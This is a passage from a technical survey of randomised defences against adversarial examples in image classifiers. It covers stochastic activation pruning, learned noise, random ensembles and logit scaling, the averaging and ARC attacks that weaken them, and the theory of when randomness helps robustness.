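A stochastic network draws random numbers each time it makes a prediction, so it can give different answers to the same image. Most designs run the image through the network several times and average the outputs. Designers hope that a perturbation computed against one set of random numbers will fail against the next. In the white-box setting that Athalye and colleagues used, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not which ones the network will draw. The attacker can still average over many draws, and doing so completely defeated one well-known early design. Several later designs report much higher robust accuracy, but their tests left out the attacks most likely to lower it.

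### Where the randomness enters

Designers have added randomness to almost every part of a network. Some add noise to the input image or transform it randomly. Others disturb the activations, and *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes three ways to do so. Stochastic activation pruning removes activations at random but tends to keep the large ones. Defensive dropout removes each activation with the same probability. A third method adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer, with a separate noise level for the first one.

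A network can also randomize its weights, either by adding noise to fixed values or by redrawing entire filters. Block switching randomly chooses which of several copies of a block processes the image. Random logit scaling changes only the network's final output scores.

### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) treats defence as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The best strategy in such games is often to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. The paper's method, SAP, randomly removes activations from a trained network and needs no further training.

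In a layer with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP gives each activation the probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ |hₖ|.

It then draws r activations with replacement, sets any that it never drew to zero, and enlarges the others to

hⱼ / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ).

The denominator is the chance of drawing activation j at least once, so each activation keeps its original value on average. For a layer with activations of 6, 3, 1 and 0 and r = 4, the three non-zero ones behave as follows:

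| Activation | Probability per draw | Chance of survival | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 97.4% | 6.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 76.0% | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34.4% | 2.91 |

Ordinary dropout would remove an activation of 6 as often as an activation of 1. SAP rarely removes large activations, so a trained network still works when SAP is added. A larger r makes the network more accurate but less random.

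Dhillon and colleagues started with a ResNet-20 that had 89.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM lowered its accuracy to 66.3% with a budget of one brightness level and to 56.4% with two. They also added SAP to a network trained partly on adversarial examples, which lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 74.1% but raised accuracy under FGSM by about eight points at budgets of 16 and 32 levels. Dropout at prediction time gave little benefit.

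Their attacker averaged gradients over several random prunings, but in most tests took only a single FGSM step. They ran an iterative attack on one version of SAP and noted that it needed much more computation and was noisier than the same attack on an ordinary network.

### Learned noise and Bayesian adversarial training

Parametric noise injection (PNI), which He, Rakin and Fan proposed in 2019, learns how much noise to add. In its basic form, it replaces a weight v with

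ṽ = v + α · η,

where the network draws η afresh from a normal distribution and α is the noise strength for that layer. Adversarial training adjusts α by gradient descent along with the weights. Noise usually makes predictions worse, so a network that learns its own noise level may also learn to reduce it.

Bayesian adversarial training has a term that discourages this. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for every weight, typically a mean and a spread, and draws a complete set of weights for each prediction. The Adv-BNN method, which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, combines such a network with adversarial training. In general form, the objective is

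min over q of E[ max over δ in S of E_w L(f_w(x + δ), y) ] + (1/N) · KL(q ‖ p).

Here q is the learned distribution of the weights w, and N is the number of training images. The last term grows as q moves away from a fixed distribution p, which keeps the spreads from shrinking to zero.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, list results for both methods and for Learn2Perturb, a successor to PNI that trains the noise and the network in turn. All three use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. In the last column, the attacker averages gradients over 80 draws:

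| Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | With 80 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 87.2% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| Adv-BNN | 82.2% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Learn2Perturb | 85.3% | 56.1% | 53.3% |

Averaging lowers accuracy by only one to three points, so most of the measured robustness doesn't come from noisy gradients. Adversarial training probably accounts for most of it, since the same paper lists 56.6% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no noise.

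### Random projection filters

Dong and Xu proposed random projection filters in 2023. Their network learns some of the filters in its first convolutional layer as usual and fills the others with random numbers from a normal distribution. Random filters can still pass on useful information because random projections roughly preserve distances. Let u be the list of pixel values in a small patch, and R a matrix of k random filters whose entries have variance 1/k. Then ‖Ru‖² equals ‖u‖² on average, with a typical relative error of

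√(2/k),

which is 20% for 50 filters and 10% for 200. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to the distances between many points at once. The later layers can therefore learn to work with any draw of the filters.

The same calculation applies to the attacker's perturbation, which also keeps roughly its original length. The random filters don't remove the perturbation, so any protection has to come from the attacker not knowing how the perturbation will reach the later layers.

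In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared random projection filters with ordinary adversarial training on four sets of medical images. The filters raised accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 by about eight points on each set. AutoAttack's standard version doesn't average over random draws, so the gain may be smaller against an attacker who does.

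### Averaging over the randomness

The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). That paper used it to make adversarial examples that still work when someone views them from a different angle. Against a stochastic network, the attacker looks for one perturbation that works well on average:

max over δ in S of E_t[ L(f_t(x + δ), y) ],

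where t stands for all the random numbers in one prediction. If their distribution doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it from n draws:

∇ₓ E_t[L] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f_tᵢ(x + δ), y).

For SAP this is only approximate, because the chance of keeping an activation depends on the image.

Let μ be the true average gradient and Σ the covariance of the gradient from a single draw. With n independent draws, the covariance of the estimate is Σ/n, and its typical error is

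√(tr Σ / n),

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances over all the pixels. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. Suppose the error of a single draw is ten times as long as μ. The table shows how well the estimate points in the right direction, and how many forward and backward passes a 100-step attack on one image needs:

| Draws per step | Typical angle to the true gradient | Share of the best possible progress per step | Passes |
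|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84° | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 72° | 30% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 45° | 71% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 18° | 95% | 100,000 |

With 100 draws per step, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 100 million passes. An iterative attack can often use fewer draws because it uses new random numbers at every step, so some of the errors cancel across steps.

The attacker also has to decide whether to average the losses or the predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Averaging the cross-entropy losses gives the draw that is already wrong 49 times as much influence on the gradient with respect to the logits, while averaging the probabilities before computing the loss gives both draws equal influence. If the network predicts by averaging probabilities, the second method directly targets the average that the attacker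 has to change.

### How averaging broke activation pruning

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP by combining EOT with an iterative attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Dhillon and colleagues had already averaged gradients, so the main difference was probably the number of steps. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 iterations, depending on how long the attacks took to converge.

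SAP's rescaling can also cause numerical problems for an attacker. When an activation is very unlikely to survive, differentiating its rescaled value means subtracting two huge, nearly equal numbers. Rounding errors can easily distort the result, which makes the gradient look less useful than it is.

SAP keeps every activation the same on average, so the pruned networks behave much like the original, which had little robustness. A perturbation that fools the original is therefore likely to fool most of the pruned versions too.

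In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that SAP's gradients vary too little from draw to draw. They trained five networks separately, kept the lower part of each as a parallel channel, and trained a shared upper part that works with any of them. The network picks one channel at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, succeeded on 22.2% of images against this network, compared with 93.3% for SAP and 100% for an ordinary network. With nine channels, the success rate fell to 12.1%.

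They didn't report a test with EOT, which would be unusually easy here. With five channels there are only five possible networks, so an attacker can compute the exact average of their gradients. The C&W attack is also poorly suited to stochastic networks, because it stops just past the decision boundary and a new random draw can move that boundary.

Tan, Elovici and Binder (2019), in *Exploring the Back Alleys*, found the same weakness with networks whose weights and activations take only two values. On MNIST, the C&W attack succeeded on 98% of images when these values were set by a fixed rule, but on only 30% when they were set at random. Iterative FGSM with a budget of 32/255 succeeded on 100% and 59% respectively. Random rotations and shifts were added to the C&W attack so that it had to move further past the boundary, which improved it in 9 of 12 tests on stochastic networks.

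### How the number of draws affects the result

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, separated the attacker's draws from those the network makes when it classifies the attacked image. For a linear classifier, they showed that a perturbation δ fails to reach a given wrong class if

margin / (‖g‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖.

The margin is the correct class's lead over the wrong class, g is the gradient of that lead, and α is the angle between the attack and the most damaging direction. All three depend on the network's random draws. If the margin is 1 and ‖g‖ is 2, an attack in the most damaging direction needs a length of 0.5. At an angle of 60° it needs a length of 1, and at 90° or more it cannot succeed.

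More draws give the attacker a better estimate of the gradient, which reduces the angle. In Däubener and Fischer's experiments, accuracy under attack fell as they raised the attacker's draws from 1 to 100 or more. A stochastic network's robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how many draws the attacker used.

The number of samples the defender draws matters much less. Drawing more makes g less noisy, which also reduces the angle, but it makes g shorter too, and the two effects cancel. On average, the attack lowers the margin by the same amount however many samples the defender draws.

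The results below are for two of their networks. One draws its weights from a learned distribution and classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing images. The other is a wide residual network that uses dropout when it predicts on CIFAR-10. The attack took one step based on 100 draws, with ℓ2 budgets of 1.5 and 0.3:

| Defender's draws | Random weights, clean | Random weights, attacked | Dropout, clean | Dropout, attacked |
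|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.15% | 44.67% | 92.68% | 47.18% |
| 5 | 84.29% | 47.08% | 93.51% | 47.00% |
| 10 | 85.02% | 47.23% | 93.60% | 47.01% |
| 100 | 85.72% | 47.96% | 93.69% | 47.02% |

Accuracy under attack hardly changes for the dropout network. For the other network, it rises by three points and clean accuracy rises by more than six, probably because predictions from a single draw of its weights are often wrong even without an attack.

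Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker can't fully cancel the effect of the network's randomness, because its draws remain unpredictable. This protection weakens as the defender averages more draws, since the prediction then approaches that of a fixed network.

The number of random draws the defender uses per prediction matters more if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose an attacked image fools 30% of single draws. If the network uses one draw per prediction, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If it averages many draws, it will probably give the right answer every time. Measuring accuracy with one attempt per image hides this difference.

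### High robustness without adversarial training

Some of the highest reported figures come from stochastic networks that had no adversarial training. Yang and colleagues' own method, MFDV-SNN, adds normally distributed noise to the features just before the last layer and rewards the network for increasing it. The training loss is

cross-entropy − λ₁ Σ ln(σᵢ + Δᵢ) + λ₂ ‖w‖²,

where σᵢ is the noise level for feature i, Δᵢ is a small step, and w is the weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 93.7% clean accuracy. It kept 79.6% under 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and 79.2% when the attacker averaged over 80 draws. That is higher than the best AutoAttack result on RobustBench, 75.28%.

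Yang and colleagues took the EOT result as confirmation that their method doesn't obscure gradients. But EOT only removes the effect of noise, and the noise in this network barely affects the gradient. Only a linear layer follows it, so the logits are

W(h(x) + n) + b,

where h(x) is the features and n is the noise. The noise shifts the logits by Wn, which doesn't depend on the image. The gradient of the difference between any two logits is therefore the same for every draw, and averaging has almost nothing to correct.

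Several details suggest that the attacks were too weak:

- PGD took ten steps of ε/10, the setting that proved too weak in the original test of the ADP ensemble.
- Raising the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy only from 86.9% to 84.5%.
- At 32/255, the black-box Square Attack left 18.6% accuracy and 100-step PGD left 26.4%, which suggests gradient masking.

The paper concludes that none of Athalye and colleagues' five signs of gradient masking applies. For the black-box sign, it compares PGD with attacks that change one or two pixels, which left 85.4% and 80.4% accuracy. Attacks on three and five pixels left 76.0% and 68.0%, both below the PGD figure, although changing a few pixels by any amount is a different kind of budget from PGD's. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against using the list this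 way because the five signs don't cover every case, so a stochastic defence can show none of them and still owe most of its robustness to obscured gradients.

One possible cause is very large logits. The network can compensate for growing noise by making its features larger, and if the logits grow too, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. AutoAttack would help test this, because one of its losses doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The noise-free logits are the average of the noisy ones, so an evaluator could run AutoAttack with the noise switched off and then try the attacked images on the noisy network. Yang and colleagues report no such test, so the 79% figure is weak evidence of robustness.

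### Lipschitz layers with random attention

Dhar and colleagues' method, HyCAS, combines randomness with limits on how much each layer can enlarge a change to its input. It replaces each convolution with three parallel streams and takes a weighted average of their outputs. One stream uses convolutions rescaled so that they can't enlarge a change, another uses random projection filters with the same limit, and the third also removes fine, high-frequency patterns. Each stream multiplies its features by a random mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the original features. This step can at most double a change.

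If the whole network can at most double a change, a perturbation δ moves each logit by no more than 2‖δ‖. The gap between the two highest logits, Δ, then shrinks by no more than 4‖δ‖, so the prediction is safe within an ℓ2 distance of

r = Δ / 4.

HyCAS has a second certificate from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. On CIFAR-10, Dhar and colleagues report 44.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.75, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier method they tested. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74. HyCAS certifies 23.4% of images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so it would certify between 12.5% and 23.4% at the standard budget.

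There are two reasons to doubt the Δ/4 certificate. The proof requires the mask to be independent of the features, but the appendix describes computing it from the features and then adding noise. If the code does this, the proof doesn't apply. The limits on how much each block can enlarge a change also multiply, so ten blocks that each double a change could enlarge it 1,024 times. HyCAS rescales the last layer to bring the total limit back to 2, but this shrinks the gap between the logits by the same factor. A certified distance of 2.0 needs a gap of 8, which is hard to reconcile with such rescaling in a network as deep as its ResNet-110.

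These doubts affect the reported results. With a noise level of 0.25 and 100,000 samples, ordinary randomised smoothing can't certify distances above about 0.95. Yet at this noise level, HyCAS reports certified accuracy of 36.5% at a distance of 1.0 and 8.5% at 2.0.

The tests under attack used adversarial training, with these results at ε = 8/255:

| Images | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | Random projection filters, AutoAttack | HyCAS, AutoAttack | HyCAS, clean |
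|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 74.2% | 82.5% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Tissue samples | 76.3% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| Skin lesions | 54.2% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Retinas | 58.3% | 66.4% | 71.8% | 77.6% |

HyCAS loses only about three points of accuracy under AutoAttack on chest X-rays and tissue samples. But Dhar and colleagues kept the random numbers fixed while they generated each attack, then drew new ones to classify the result. Each attack was therefore optimised against a single draw and succeeded only if the perturbation transferred to another. They argue that fixed noise keeps the gradients well defined, so the gains don't come from gradient masking. But fixing the noise also prevents the attack from averaging over draws, even across its steps. They note that attackers have often defeated randomised defences by averaging over the noise, but they report no EOT test of HyCAS.

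The tables also list identical HyCAS results for PGD and the stronger APGD on all four image sets at both budgets, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

HyCAS needs about 15 times as much computation per prediction as an ordinary network. A thorough evaluation using an EOT attack with 20 draws would therefore take about 300 times as much computation as a single-draw attack on the ordinary network.

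### Defences against query attacks

Some stochastic defences are meant to stop only black-box attackers who query a service. Score-based attacks such as Square Attack need the score for each class, while label-only attacks need only the predicted class. Noise is a bigger obstacle for these attackers because averaging it out takes extra queries, which can be costly or attract attention. Tan and colleagues found that, against stochastic networks, a label-only attack that follows the decision boundary did worse than their other attacks, even when it averaged several queries.

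Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, proposed multiplying all the logits by a new random number for each query:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b.

Both limits are positive, so the class with the highest score stays the same, and so does accuracy. An attacker who compares the scores of two similar images can't tell whether a difference comes from the images or from m. However, the reported confidence becomes less reliable. The average calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

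With a budget of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against an undefended ResNet-18. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, it succeeded on 43%. Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker average the replies to repeated queries:

| Defence | 1 query per step | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
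| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 73.2% |
| Noise added to the image | 56.8% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Noise added to the features | 58.9% | 71.6% | 83.9% |

Scaling resists the attack better than the other defences, but the attack still succeeds on almost three quarters of the images when it uses 100 queries per step.

An attack that uses ratios of logit differences would probably work better against this defence than averaging. In the paper's threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, and the ratio of two differences between them doesn't depend on the scale m. For example, logits of 6, 4 and 1 give (6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = 0.4, and multiplying all three by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio cancels the scale in the same way. Square Attack could use it to guide its search with one query per step, and random scaling would then have no effect.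 If the service returned probabilities, the attacker could take their logarithms first, although a large m would round many of the probabilities to 0 or 1.

Random logit scaling doesn't affect a white-box attacker, who can ignore the scaling, or a label-only attacker, who never sees the scores. Every adversarial example for the original network still works. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore present it as a defence against score-based attacks only, and note that label-only attacks usually need far more queries.

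## Deterministic and stochastic designs compared

Averaging a stochastic network's output over many draws makes it nearly deterministic, so randomness is useful only if a fresh draw for each prediction does something the average does not. In theory, choosing among fixed networks at random can beat every one of them when they fail on different perturbations. In the best-matched experiment so far, choosing one of four networks at random gave almost the same robust accuracy as averaging all four, with a quarter of the computation. That result assumes the attacker gets only one attempt per image, and repeated attempts would remove the benefit.

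### Expected accuracy and repeated attempts

The robust accuracy of a stochastic network can mean two things. Expected accuracy allows the attacker one attempt per image. If the worst permitted perturbation fools the network on a share q of its draws, the image counts as 1 − q, and expected accuracy is the average over all test images. The stricter measure counts an image as robust only if the network is right on all of N attempts. When the attacker submits the same altered image each time, this has probability

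(1 − q)ᴺ.

With q = 0.2 and ten attempts, it is about 0.11, so the attacker gets at least one error with probability 0.89.

For a fixed network, q is either 0 or 1 and the two measures agree. For a stochastic one, the difference depends on how the errors are spread over the images. These three networks have the same expected accuracy:

| Network | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
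| Fixed, fooled on 20% of images | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Stochastic, q = 0.5 on 40% of images | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| Stochastic, q = 0.2 on every image | 80% | 51% | 11% |

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a perturbation. If a network misclassifies an unaltered image on 5% of random draws, submitting the image 100 times produces at least one error with probability 99%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, and advised designers to avoid randomness in white-box defences where they can. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, answered that expected accuracy correctly measures the long-run average, which is what interests them. The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. Someone trying to get a banned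 picture past a filter needs only one success and can keep uploading it. If a thousand cars each read an altered road sign once, expected accuracy can be used to estimate how many will misread it.

Tan and colleagues' more practical reply is that a service can easily notice many nearly identical requests. This helps only if the service looks for them, and ten attempts may be too few to stand out.

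### Where the advantage comes from

Suppose two classifiers are both right about an image, but perturbation A fools only the first and perturbation B fools only the second:

| Perturbation | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | One of the two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right half the time |
| B | right | wrong | right half the time |

An attacker who knows which classifier will answer always wins. If the defender picks the classifier by coin toss after the attacker has chosen an attack, the attacker wins only half the time. This is a version of the game matching pennies, in which a predictable player does badly.

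Averaging the two classifiers' scores could do better or worse than choosing between them by coin flip. If the fooled classifier prefers the wrong class by 1 and the other prefers the right class by 3, the average is right under both perturbations. If the margins are swapped, the average is wrong under both.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turned this game into an exact formula. Risk here means the expected share of errors under the best possible attack, and

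risk of the mix = average risk of its members − average gap.

The gap for an image is the share of the mix that the attacker could fool by using a separate perturbation for each classifier, minus the largest share that any single perturbation fools. In the game above, it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A mix beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. In one of the paper's two-class examples, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mix of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

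Mixing classifiers gives no advantage if their decision boundaries are parallel, because a perturbation that crosses the further boundary also crosses the nearer one. At the other extreme, an infinite family of linear classifiers can be constructed around a single data point so that only one perturbation fools each classifier. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but a random choice among them has a risk of 0. A fixed classifier that gives the correct answer for this point everywhere would also have a risk of 0, so mixing has an advantage only over the classifiers the defender was allowed to use.

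An earlier paper, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), proved a broader claim. For any fixed classifier, some random mix of it and a second classifier does better, where the second is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. In the paper's toy example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. An even mix makes 6 of the old attacks succeed only half the time and adds 3 new ones with the same success rate, leaving an average of 6.5.

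The theorem assumes that the attacker is penalised for every image changed, or for the size of the changes. Robust accuracy as researchers normally measure it includes no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies the game in which the attacker can also randomise and finds that it has an equilibrium, but this doesn't show that the defender's equilibrium strategy has to be random.

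### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, for any stochastic classifier some deterministic classifier has the same or lower risk. Suppose the stochastic classifier answers "cat" with probability p(x) and "dog" otherwise. A deterministic classifier can compute p(x) and answer "cat" whenever p(x) exceeds a set threshold. Drawing a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each prediction would reproduce the stochastic classifier.

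Suppose someone attacks a picture of a dog. The best perturbation is the one that makes p(x) as large as possible, whatever the threshold, so hiding the threshold doesn't hinder the attacker. The stochastic classifier's risk is at least the average risk over all thresholds, so at least one fixed threshold has a risk no higher than the stochastic classifier's.

The fixed classifier that matches a random choice among several networks is a weighted vote, and the one that matches a network adding noise to the image is a form of randomised smoothing. Both fixed classifiers need more computation per prediction, because the first has to run every network and the second has to process many noisy copies of the image. So in two-class tasks, randomness can save computation but can't raise robust accuracy above what fixed classifiers can reach.

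With more classes, the result no longer holds. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five points in a ring, each from a different class. The permitted changes to neighbouring points overlap, so an altered image in an overlap could have come from either point. A fixed classifier must choose one label there, so the attacker can fool it on the other point. It can protect at most two of the five points, which gives a risk of 3/5. A classifier that tosses a coin in each overlap to choose between the two labels is right at least half the time on every point, which gives a risk of 1/2.

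No classifier can do better than 1/2 in this ring, because where two neighbours overlap, the chances of being right about each can't add up to more than 1. In a ring of four or six points the advantage disappears, since a fixed classifier can protect every second point. The 2025 paper also constructs cases in which the advantage comes close to 1/2.

Such overlaps require two images of different classes within 2ε of each other. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, this means they differ by at most 16 brightness levels in every colour channel of every pixel, which is probably very rare for photographs of different things. If there are no such pairs, the best fixed classifier and the best stochastic one both have zero risk. The practical case for randomness therefore depends on the limits of the networks people can train.

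### A random ensemble and the attack that exposed it

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea with the random ensemble that Zhang and colleagues later broke. It had two networks, the first trained with PGD and the second trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the first. For each prediction, the ensemble used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 42% for the first network alone.

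The attack computed the exact average loss over the two networks, so it had no noise to average out. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the average loss was the wrong objective. Suppose one classifier fails when a point moves more than 0.9 to the right, another fails when it moves more than 0.9 upwards, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The average gradient points diagonally, so PGD moves the point 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, which fools neither classifier. Spending the whole budget on moving right would have fooled the first. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that attacking an average can be arbitrarily ineffective.

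Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble uses most. It approximates each network by a linear function, finds the nearest decision boundary, and adds just enough change in that direction to cross it. ARC keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. It repeats this for many small steps. These are results for ensembles trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

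| Network and data | First network alone, PGD | Random ensemble, PGD on average loss | Random ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The table compares single networks under PGD with ensembles under ARC, so part of the difference could come from the attack. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the ResNet-20 ensemble used each network, and its accuracy under ARC was highest when it always used the first one. Restarting PGD ten times did not reveal the problem. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.80% to 62.95%, because a higher average loss did not make the attack more effective.

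Simple arithmetic could have caught the error. The second network has no robustness of its own. On the 58% of images where PGD fools the first network, the attacker can aim at that network and succeed 80% of the time. On the other 42%, the attacker can aim at the second and succeed 20% of the time. Expected accuracy is therefore at most

0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.45,

so the reported 55% was impossible.

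Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later showed exactly when mixing two networks helps. It helps only if the difference between the two networks' risks is smaller than the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. When this condition holds, the best mix is always half and half. The condition is hard to meet if the second network is very weak.

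### Low transfer and switching between tickets

Fu and colleagues built a stochastic defence from robust scratch tickets, the subnetworks they had found in untrained random networks. Adversarial examples made for one ticket transferred poorly to tickets of other sparsities drawn from the same random network, so the defence chooses a ticket at random for each prediction. Comparing this defence with a single fixed ticket tests the effect of random choice better than comparing it with a dense network, because both use sparse networks with untrained weights.

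But low transfer is weak evidence that random switching will work. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested switching among three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes adversarial examples transfer less. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on examples made for the others. With random switching, the ensemble kept 43.36% accuracy under PGD on the average loss at ε = 8/255, but only 14.88% under ARC. At 14.88% accuracy, an altered image fools more than 2.5 of the three networks on average. Some perturbations evidently fool all three, although an attack on one network seldom finds them.

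Fu and colleagues published their defence before ARC existed, so they could not test against it. A fair comparison would require running ARC on the full set of tickets and on each ticket alone. It would also require tickets as good as the originals, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce on CIFAR-10.

### The closest matched comparison

In the 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag also proposed BARRE, a better way to train random ensembles. The first network goes through PGD adversarial training. Each later network starts from the previous one's weights and trains on adversarial examples made for the whole ensemble, including the network being trained. The algorithm also adjusts how often the ensemble uses each network.

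They compared BARRE with MRBoost, Zhang and colleagues' method for training networks whose scores are then averaged. Both used the same architectures, data, budget and training settings, and ARC attacked both. One test comes close to isolating randomness, because it took networks trained with MRBoost and chose among them at random instead of averaging them. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

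| Networks | Prediction | Clean | ARC | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, PGD-trained | fixed | 80.96% | 48.72% | 1.1 billion |
| Four, trained independently | random choice | 80.99% | 51.43% | 1.1 billion |
| Four, MRBoost | random choice | 83.13% | 51.82% | 1.1 billion |
| Four, MRBoost | average | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4.4 billion |
| Four, BARRE | random choice | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1.1 billion |

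Averaging MRBoost's networks gives 0.3 points more robust accuracy and 1.9 points more clean accuracy than choosing one at random. Training designed for random choice closes the gap in robust accuracy but not in clean accuracy. With two smaller architectures, BARRE and the averaged ensemble were also within 0.1 points of each other under ARC. Random choice matched but did not exceed the robustness of averaging, using a quarter of the computation and the same memory.

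The random ensemble gains 3.4 points over a single network that needs the same computation. Most of this gain comes from having several networks, since four trained independently already gain 2.7 points. In theory, the gain could be far larger. If each of four networks fails on 51% of images and no perturbation fools more than one of them, the risk could fall to about 13%. The measured risk for the independent networks was 48.6%, so adversarially trained networks mostly fail on the same perturbations.

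Repeated attempts would remove the gain. All these ensembles contain the same PGD-trained first network, so an attacker can target that network alone and resubmit the image until the ensemble selects it. If the four networks are equally likely to be selected, ten attempts have a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. Against an attacker who can keep resubmitting, the random ensemble's accuracy can't exceed the first network's 48.72%, while the averaged ensemble's accuracy stays at 52.15%.

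These figures warrant some caution. The averaged ensemble has exactly the same clean and robust accuracy with three ResNet-18 networks as with four, which may be a copying error. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC for random ensembles and did not report AutoAttack results for the averaged ones. ARC may not be the strongest attack on random ensembles either. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) defines two properties that a good attack on a mixture should have, finds that no existing attack has both, and proposes a new attack. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia et al., 2025) presents that attack in full.

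### The trade-off in random preprocessing

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection to defences that transform the image at random before classifying it. They found that most had too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, with no averaging over random draws by the attacker. They also described a trade-off in which the network must give the same answer whatever the random transformation to stay accurate, but the better it learns to do so, the less the randomness interferes with an attack.

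Däubener and Fischer simulated gradients as random vectors with 1,000 entries and found that the angle between the attack and the most damaging direction grew with the variance between draws and shrank as the average gradient got longer. Training a network to give the same output whatever random numbers it draws would usually reduce that variance and so weaken the protection.

Random ensembles can partly avoid this trade-off. Their members need to agree on unaltered images but can differ in which perturbations fool them, as in the two-classifier game. The BARRE ensemble had higher clean accuracy and higher expected robust accuracy than the single network.

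Fixing the random numbers in advance would deal with repeated attempts. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that if a random classifier reuses one large enough set of draws for every prediction, its adversarial loss is very likely to be nearly the same as the original's. The network is then fixed, so evaluators can test it with ordinary attacks. Lucas and colleagues similarly argue that a truly robust defence should lose little when made deterministic.

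### Comparisons that do not isolate randomness

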